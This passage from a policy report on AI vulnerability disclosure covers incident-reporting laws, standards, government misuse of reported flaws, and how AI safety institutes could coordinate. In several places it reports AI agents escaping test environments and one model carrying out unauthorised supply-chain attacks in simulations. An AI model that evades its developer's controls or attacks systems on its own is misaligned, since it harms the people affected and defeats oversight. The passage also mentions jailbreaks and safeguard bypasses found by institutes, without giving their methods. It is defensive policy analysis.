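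If the outside researchers' account of RubyGems is right, OpenAI reported the less dangerous of the two events. It may have filed the wiki report as a precaution. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that reporting under the code of practice is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes such filings less risky. The code also calls for companies to consider near misses when they reassess their safety measures, though it doesn't clearly require companies to report them.

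American state law is even less likely to cover these escapes. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face break-in met every part of the deception category. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell at first whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and the financial damage was limited. Arnold and Llerena object that a company may have to investigate an event to learn whether it meets the definition, even though the report is supposed to provide that kind of information.

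California's governor has ordered state agencies to recommend a new definition that covers such cases. LawAI suggests making observable events reportable whether or not they cause harm, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own. Countries could also align these triggers more easily, because regulators in Brussels and Sacramento can agree that a model left its test environment without agreeing on how much it increased catastrophic risk.

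### Standards that could align the duties

No existing standard covers the whole of Company C's problem, but several cover parts of it.

| Standard | Covers | Written for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD common reporting framework (2025) | Incidents and hazards | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 29147 | Disclosing vulnerabilities | No |
| ISO/IEC 30111 | Handling vulnerabilities inside a company | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security of AI systems, including vulnerability disclosure | Yes |

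The OECD's framework is the closest to a common form for governments. Only seven of its 29 fields are required, according to Longpre and colleagues. The fields cover the event, the type and severity of harm, the people and economic sector affected, and the AI system's data, model, task and output. A country can adopt the fields while keeping its own deadlines and thresholds.

The framework would suit a report that a chatbot had injured a patient by giving the wrong dose. It is less suitable for a report on the exploited assistant, because a repair team needs to know the exact version, how the attacker got in and how to reproduce the attack. Adding a CVE ID and a link to the technical record would be simpler than adding all those fields to a form about harm.

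ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a company receives vulnerability reports from outsiders and publishes advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work in between, from checking a report to developing and releasing a fix. Neither sets a legal deadline, but a company that follows them will have most of the facts regulators want. Both standards need some adaptation for AI, since checking a report may mean running a prompt hundreds of times.

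ETSI, a European standards body, published EN 304 223 in late 2025. It requires organisations that develop or operate AI systems to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. Developers must also have a plan for models that they cannot easily update, and must treat a major update as a new release for security purposes. *Europe's New AI Security Standard* (Woolslayer, 2026) describes these duties. Woolslayer, who works for HackerOne, a company that sells disclosure programmes, expects EU countries to adopt the standard by late 2026 but acknowledges that it is not itself a legal requirement. It may still influence auditors and buyers. For example, a hospital could refuse to buy an assistant from a company that provides no way to report flaws.

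The delay to the high-risk rules gives the EU a chance to use the OECD's fields. The 2025 draft guidance on Article 73 includes a reporting template (DLA Piper, 2025). If the Commission matches the final template to the OECD's framework before December 2027, companies won't have to build one reporting system and then replace it.

### Governments could exploit the flaws they receive

Every early report gives a government information about a flaw that attackers could use. Some governments keep such flaws secret so they can use them for intelligence work. The US National Security Agency kept a Windows vulnerability secret for years, and reportedly warned Microsoft only after losing control of the tool it used to exploit it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later. In May, the WannaCry attack used the same vulnerability to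 disrupt hospitals in Britain that had not installed the fix. The NSA learned of the flaw without a reporting law, but such a law could regularly supply other agencies with new flaws.

The main evidence that this happens comes from China. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the industry ministry shares the vulnerabilities it receives with other bodies, including the Ministry of State Security. Microsoft reported in 2022 that hackers based in China were using more flaws that were previously unknown, and thought this probably reflected the first full year of the reporting rules.

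The rise in attacks is weak evidence by itself, because the hackers may have become more skilled or defenders may have detected more of their work. The sharing arrangement and Recorded Future's earlier finding of suspicious delays at CNNVD make the concern much more credible. But neither the Atlantic Council study nor Microsoft traced a particular flaw from a company's mandatory report to a state attack.

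The Chinese rules may also discourage people from telling a product's maker first. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported Log4Shell to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the affected software. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

Critics make a similar objection to the EU's 24-hour reporting duty. In an open letter of October 2023, more than 50 security specialists warned that dozens of government agencies would learn of unpatched vulnerabilities. They feared that agencies would use the vulnerabilities for surveillance and that criminals would try to steal them. They wanted companies to report within 72 hours of having a fix or workaround, and governments to promise not to use the reports for intelligence or attacks. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated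 Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* likewise calls the resulting registry "an extraordinary target".

The EU's defenders reasonably reply that the duty covers only flaws that somebody is already exploiting, so secrecy has already partly failed, and that a warning can help other countries detect the same attack. Manufacturers also don't have to describe the flaw in detail until after a fix is available. A CSIRT can delay passing on a report for security reasons, under conditions the Commission set in December 2025.

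These limits make the EU's duty considerably safer than China's, but a general description can still help a skilled attacker find the flaw. An explicit ban on using the reports for intelligence would make the reporting system easier to trust, though companies would have difficulty checking that agencies obeyed it. Waiting for a fix before reporting, as the letter proposed, would be a poor rule for AI flaws because some jailbreaks may never have a complete fix, and the authorities would not hear about them while attackers used them.

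Company C must give the Chinese ministry technical details by 11 November, nine days before the fix comes out. It can protect its customers during those nine days by sending them a workaround, such as turning off the assistant's ability to send email, before it files the report.

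## What national AI safety institutes can coordinate

National AI safety institutes have staff who can test an AI model and judge how dangerous its answers are. Many of the authorities that receive flaw reports lack such staff. Ten members already work together in an international network, which makes it an obvious place to agree on common rules for AI flaws, but so far the network has concentrated on measuring what models can do. When institutes have found flaws in companies' systems, they have worked directly with the developers.

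### The network and its members

US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the network's founding document, the Seoul Statement, set no specific goals. The statement only suggested that members "may" coordinate research, share information and develop tests together.

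Experts from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul Statement but did not get seats of their own, and China has never been a member.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explained that the science of testing had to keep pace with AI, and that public trust would help people adopt AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gave a more political explanation,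 saying that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) takes part to promote practices that encourage innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

### Getting comparable results

The members' joint testing exercises showed that it is hard for two countries to get the same result from the same model. In the first exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the scores.

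Singapore's institute led a larger exercise in 2025 that tested two downloadable models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The models' safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. Automated judges also varied in how well they matched human reviewers. A third exercise tested AI agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information, mainly to find problems with the testing methods.

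A developer that retests a jailbreak only in English may declare it fixed while it still works in Telugu, so a flaw report should state the language of every test.

Chance can also make two institutes seem to disagree. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds in 12 of 100 attempts at the UK institute and 20 of 100 at Japan's. If the true success rate were the same in both places, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in eight. If each institute made 1,000 attempts and the rates were still 12% and 20%, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and the institutes could start looking for a difference in language, settings or model version.

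In February 2026 the network published a list of principles its members had agreed on. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, tests should be repeatable, reports should include estimates of uncertainty, and testers should consider different languages and cultures. The members had not agreed on how to test whole AI systems rather than models, or on what information to share.

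### No guidance on reporting vulnerabilities

The network does not appear to have published anything in 2025 or 2026 on how to report, number or disclose an AI flaw. Its first best-practice guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), came out in July 2026 and explicitly excludes adversarial testing to find vulnerabilities. It also does not cover tests of AI agents or the interpretation of results. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

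Some of the guide would still help people who reproduce jailbreaks. It tells testers to keep full logs, to record the model version, the provider, all relevant settings and whether safeguards were on, and to check automated judges against human judgements. The provider matters because two companies can run the same model differently, for example by compressing its weights. If a hospital in Zagreb and an institute in London get different results from one of Company B's models, they may be using differently compressed copies.

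The nearest thing to advice on sharing flaws is a July 2026 blog post by one member, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* It separates three audiences:

- The public gets enough to understand the results, but nothing that would help an attacker.
- Trusted bodies, such as governments and the network's members, can get more sensitive information under suitable controls.
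- Developers may need detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, so that they can improve their models.

The post adds that testers could send jailbreak methods securely to developers or to network members. This closely resembles the staged disclosure that would suit the researcher's chemical weapon jailbreak. But the post provides no channel, deadline or identifier, so two institutes that followed it could still warn the same company about the same jailbreak under different names.

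The Logic reported that a programme of Canada's AI safety institute would support research on sharing information about AI vulnerabilities between developers, users and regulators. Projects could get up to $700,000 over two or three years.

### Flaws that institutes have found

The institutes have a better record with individual flaws than with common rules. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described their voluntary work with the American and British institutes. Whittaker summarised these accounts for the law firm Burges Salmon in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*.

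| Institute | System | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | Two new vulnerabilities; OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day |
| UK AI Security Institute | Safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent against biological misuse | More than a dozen vulnerabilities; OpenAI changed its products, its enforcement of policies and the training of its classifiers |
| Both | Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Several kinds of bypass, including universal jailbreaks; Anthropic redesigned parts of the safeguards |

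The two flaws in ChatGPT Agent could, under certain conditions, have let an attacker control a user's session remotely and impersonate the user. They resemble conventional vulnerabilities, and a CNA could easily have recognised them. The biological safeguard flaws are closer to the jailbreaks that the CVE rules neither clearly include nor clearly exclude.

OpenAI gave the UK institute versions of its models that did not refuse requests, along with internal information from its safety monitor. An outside researcher would not have had this access and might have found fewer flaws or taken much longer. The companies chose what to describe publicly, so these cases may not show how quickly developers typically fix the flaws that institutes find.

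The fixes protected OpenAI's customers but did little for anyone else. Under the policy it adopted that November, OpenAI generally does not reserve CVE IDs for flaws on its own servers. Another company with a similar agent would have had no record to check its product against.

Institutes also publish findings that don't fit the CVE definition. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. No outside attacker was involved. A hospital could read the blog post, but its security tools could not match the finding to an AI product the hospital uses.

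### Institutes, CSIRTs and standards bodies

An institute could take on more of the work of a common standard, but two other kinds of organisation already do parts of it.

| | AI safety institute | National CSIRT | Standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Testing AI models and safeguards | Software flaws and coordinated disclosure | Writing standards, often with little deep knowledge of AI |
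| Legal power | Usually none over companies | Some receive mandatory reports, as in the EU | None, unless a law refers to its standards |
| Secrecy | Can handle dangerous results and unreleased models | Used to embargoes | Poorly suited to secrets, because many countries and companies take part |
| Trust of companies | Some developers grant deep access voluntarily | Established contacts with software suppliers | Companies help to write the standards |

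The EU is an exception because its AI Office, which represents it in the network, also enforces the AI Act and can therefore demand information that the other members have to request. But a developer may be more careful about what it tells an office that can fine it.

AI safety institutes can help countries agree on definitions because they know which distinctions matter in testing, such as whether a jailbreak works on one question or on thousands. Standards bodies are better at getting many countries to accept the same terms. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) reports that the joint committee on AI run by ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, had 39 participating and 26 observing members as of August 2024. Each country has one representative organisation on the committee, so an institute would normally advise that organisation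 instead of voting.

The committee works slowly, and ISO standards typically come up for revision every five years. Most also cost money to read, which would be a serious disadvantage for definitions that volunteers need. The institutes could publish a free working version first and submit it to the committee once people had tried it. A CSIRT should help write it, since its staff would have to apply the definitions to real reports every day.

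Institutes are the best candidates to test severity scales. They could give the same 20 jailbreaks to five member institutes, have each rate them separately on the draft scales, and publish how often the ratings agree. Few CSIRTs could judge how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, though they could run a similar trial for CVSS. A standards body would need someone else to run the trial, but it could adopt the scale that worked best.

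The experiment would work best with several countries. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which took action against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If CAISI alone had rated that jailbreak, Anthropic could have objected that the same department was judging the danger and deciding the penalty. Matching ratings from the British and Japanese institutes would have been harder to dismiss. The jailbreaks in the trial should already be fixed or harmless, so the institutes could publish the results in full.

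An institute can try to reproduce a reported jailbreak, checking whether it works, how often, and whether the resulting instructions are dangerous. A computer security incident response team (CSIRT) can verify a report of a missing login check but would usually need help assessing a chemical weapon recipe. Standards bodies don't investigate individual reports.

The main difficulty is the number of reports, which already strains CERT/CC and other coordinators. Institutes could accept only cases that seemed severe or were in dispute, and only after a CSIRT or clearinghouse had checked them for duplicates. They would also need to test the product people use. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that people mostly use AI through applications built on models. An institute that tests only the model may miss a flaw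 in the appointment assistant, because the model by itself can't send email.

**Acting as a CNA or Root.** Becoming a CNA would give an institute limited influence. Anthropic and OpenAI assign CVE IDs for their own products and would keep the right of first refusal, so the institute could mainly assign IDs to flaws in products that no other CNA covers.

An institute acting as a Root would have more influence. It could advise its CNAs on whether a developer's ban on weapon instructions is a security policy, and could overrule a developer that refused to assign an ID to a public flaw.

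Countries have good reasons to leave this job to a CSIRT. Japan's JPCERT/CC is already a Root and has the staff and procedures for daily disclosure work. Developers would also have to agree to move under a new Root, which few European CNAs have done for ENISA. An institute that overruled a developer could lose the access to models that the developer gives it voluntarily. It would be simpler for JPCERT/CC to remain the Root and ask Japan's institute for a technical opinion. The United States could do something similar inside one agency, because NIST houses both CAISI and the National Vulnerability Database. A standards body would be the weakest choice, since it has no staff for decisions due within 72 hours.

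**Passing restricted findings to counterparts.** Suppose the researcher reports the chemical weapon jailbreak to the UK institute. Its Canadian and Japanese counterparts could check whether the same text works on models from companies in their own countries. The institutes could share the jailbreak only with people who can test it. CSIRTs are better placed to distribute filters and public warnings, because they have more experience with embargoes and have contacts in many more countries.

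Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. For this jailbreak, the institutes could send the list of affected models to every member and restrict the weapon instructions to a few experts. The jailbreak paragraph is harder to decide on, because a member needs it to run tests but could also leak it or pass it to an intelligence service.

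### Three possible memberships

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposed three groups of countries that could set AI standards and rated each on speed, legitimacy and expertise. It treated the groups as complementary because different standards need different participants. Events since 2024 allow a partial test of this proposal.

| Group | Ratings in 2024 | Example of a suitable standard | What has happened |
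|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul Declaration | Fast and expert, but low legitimacy | Safety thresholds for advanced models | A network with similar members has published guidance on testing |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium speed and legitimacy, high expertise | Incident response and recovery plans | The US and China agreed on an incident channel in September 2026 |
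| A globally inclusive group, based on the ISO/IEC committee | Slow, with high legitimacy but low expertise | Shared methods for understanding how models work | The committee had published 31 AI standards by August 2024 |

The present network is close to the proposed group of Seoul signatories, with Kenya added and without separate seats for Germany and Italy. It published its first best-practice guide 20 months after its first meeting, which is quick compared with ISO but slow for AI. The members do not appear to have agreed on any safety thresholds, although the proposal assumed that like-minded governments would find it easier to agree on how much risk to accept. They have agreed on how to run tests, but their guide does not cover how to interpret the results. Rules for documenting a flaw would suit them better than rules for when to withdraw a model, because members can keep good records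 without accepting the same level of risk.

**The globally inclusive group** would be the best forum for definitions, which are useful only if many countries adopt them. But political support for worldwide rules is weak. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His objection need not stop work on terminology, because a voluntary ISO standard is not regulation, but it would probably stop an attempt to make such a standard compulsory everywhere.

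### The US–China incident channel

Incident response, the subject suggested by the second model, turned out to be something the American and Chinese governments could agree on. That model had seemed the least likely in 2024, because American officials distrusted China's role in international standards.

On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed to China a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026) reported that he wanted the two leading AI powers to be more open with each other. China's state news agency, Xinhua, said only that the two sides had discussed AI. Bessent had kept chip export controls out of the proposal, and Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

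The U.S. and China reached an agreement within a week, after President Xi visited Washington. They announced a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. But Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

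On 10 November Bessent still spoke of having agreed to establish the channel. He also expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent's main AI announcement after the Shenzhen summit was that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government appears to have announced that the channel is working.

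The 2024 proposal was therefore right about the subject but wrong about who would negotiate. It called for technical institutes to work out standards with a Chinese counterpart, whereas political leaders and a finance minister made this agreement. That helps explain why the agreement was reached quickly and why it is vague.

Even a working channel would cover only part of what a vulnerability standard needs. If an American company's AI agent broke into a hospital's network in Chengdu, the US government could use the channel to warn the Chinese government. The researcher's jailbreak might not qualify for a warning because it has not caused an incident, even though it produces weapon instructions on models that people in both countries can download. The two governments would also have no common name for the jailbreak.

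The two governments could fix some of this without sharing secrets. They could define incidents by observable events, as LawAI suggested for California, and put existing identifiers in every alert. The planned exchange on testing would be a good place to agree on what a flaw report should contain. The governments are much less likely to share detailed reports of unpublished flaws, since each has reason to fear that the other would exploit those flaws.

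### Access, changing mandates and missing countries

Institutes outside the EU depend largely on companies' voluntary cooperation. For example, Canada's institute signed a memorandum of understanding with the Canadian AI company Cohere, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. A company with something to hide can decline to take part, or allow tests of its chatbot but not of its agents. A common standard shouldn't rely on institutes to discover flaws, because they will cover the most cooperative companies best. Reports from outside researchers can partly make up for this.

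Governments also change what they want from these bodies. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025, and the American one dropped "Safety" too. NIST's AI Safety Consortium did the same in 2026 and put new emphasis on innovation and adoption, according to The National (2026). A stronger focus on security could encourage work on vulnerabilities, but these changes make an institute a risky place to keep a database that has to last for decades. Canada's government is investing $50 million to expand its institute, according to ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, but a later government could choose different priorities.

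Closer ties to national security help an institute get classified advice on weapons and cyberattacks, but they also give foreign developers a reason to withhold reports. The UK institute wrote its advice on bypass disclosure with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. A Chinese company that found a jailbreak affecting both its own model and a British one might hesitate to report it to the institute, even if the institute promised to use the report only for defence. Industry sharing groups avoid some of this suspicion, but they bring in competitors' interests.

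Most countries have no seat in the network. Croatia is represented through the EU, so the hospital in Zagreb could benefit from the AI Office's work. The Philippines takes part in the ISO/IEC committee but is not represented in the network. A hospital in Manila could still contact its national CSIRT, which would need a public record or a trusted contact at an institute abroad. The network could help by naming one member to answer questions from CSIRTs in countries without an institute. It could also publish every finding that is safe to release, with an identifier those CSIRTs can look up.
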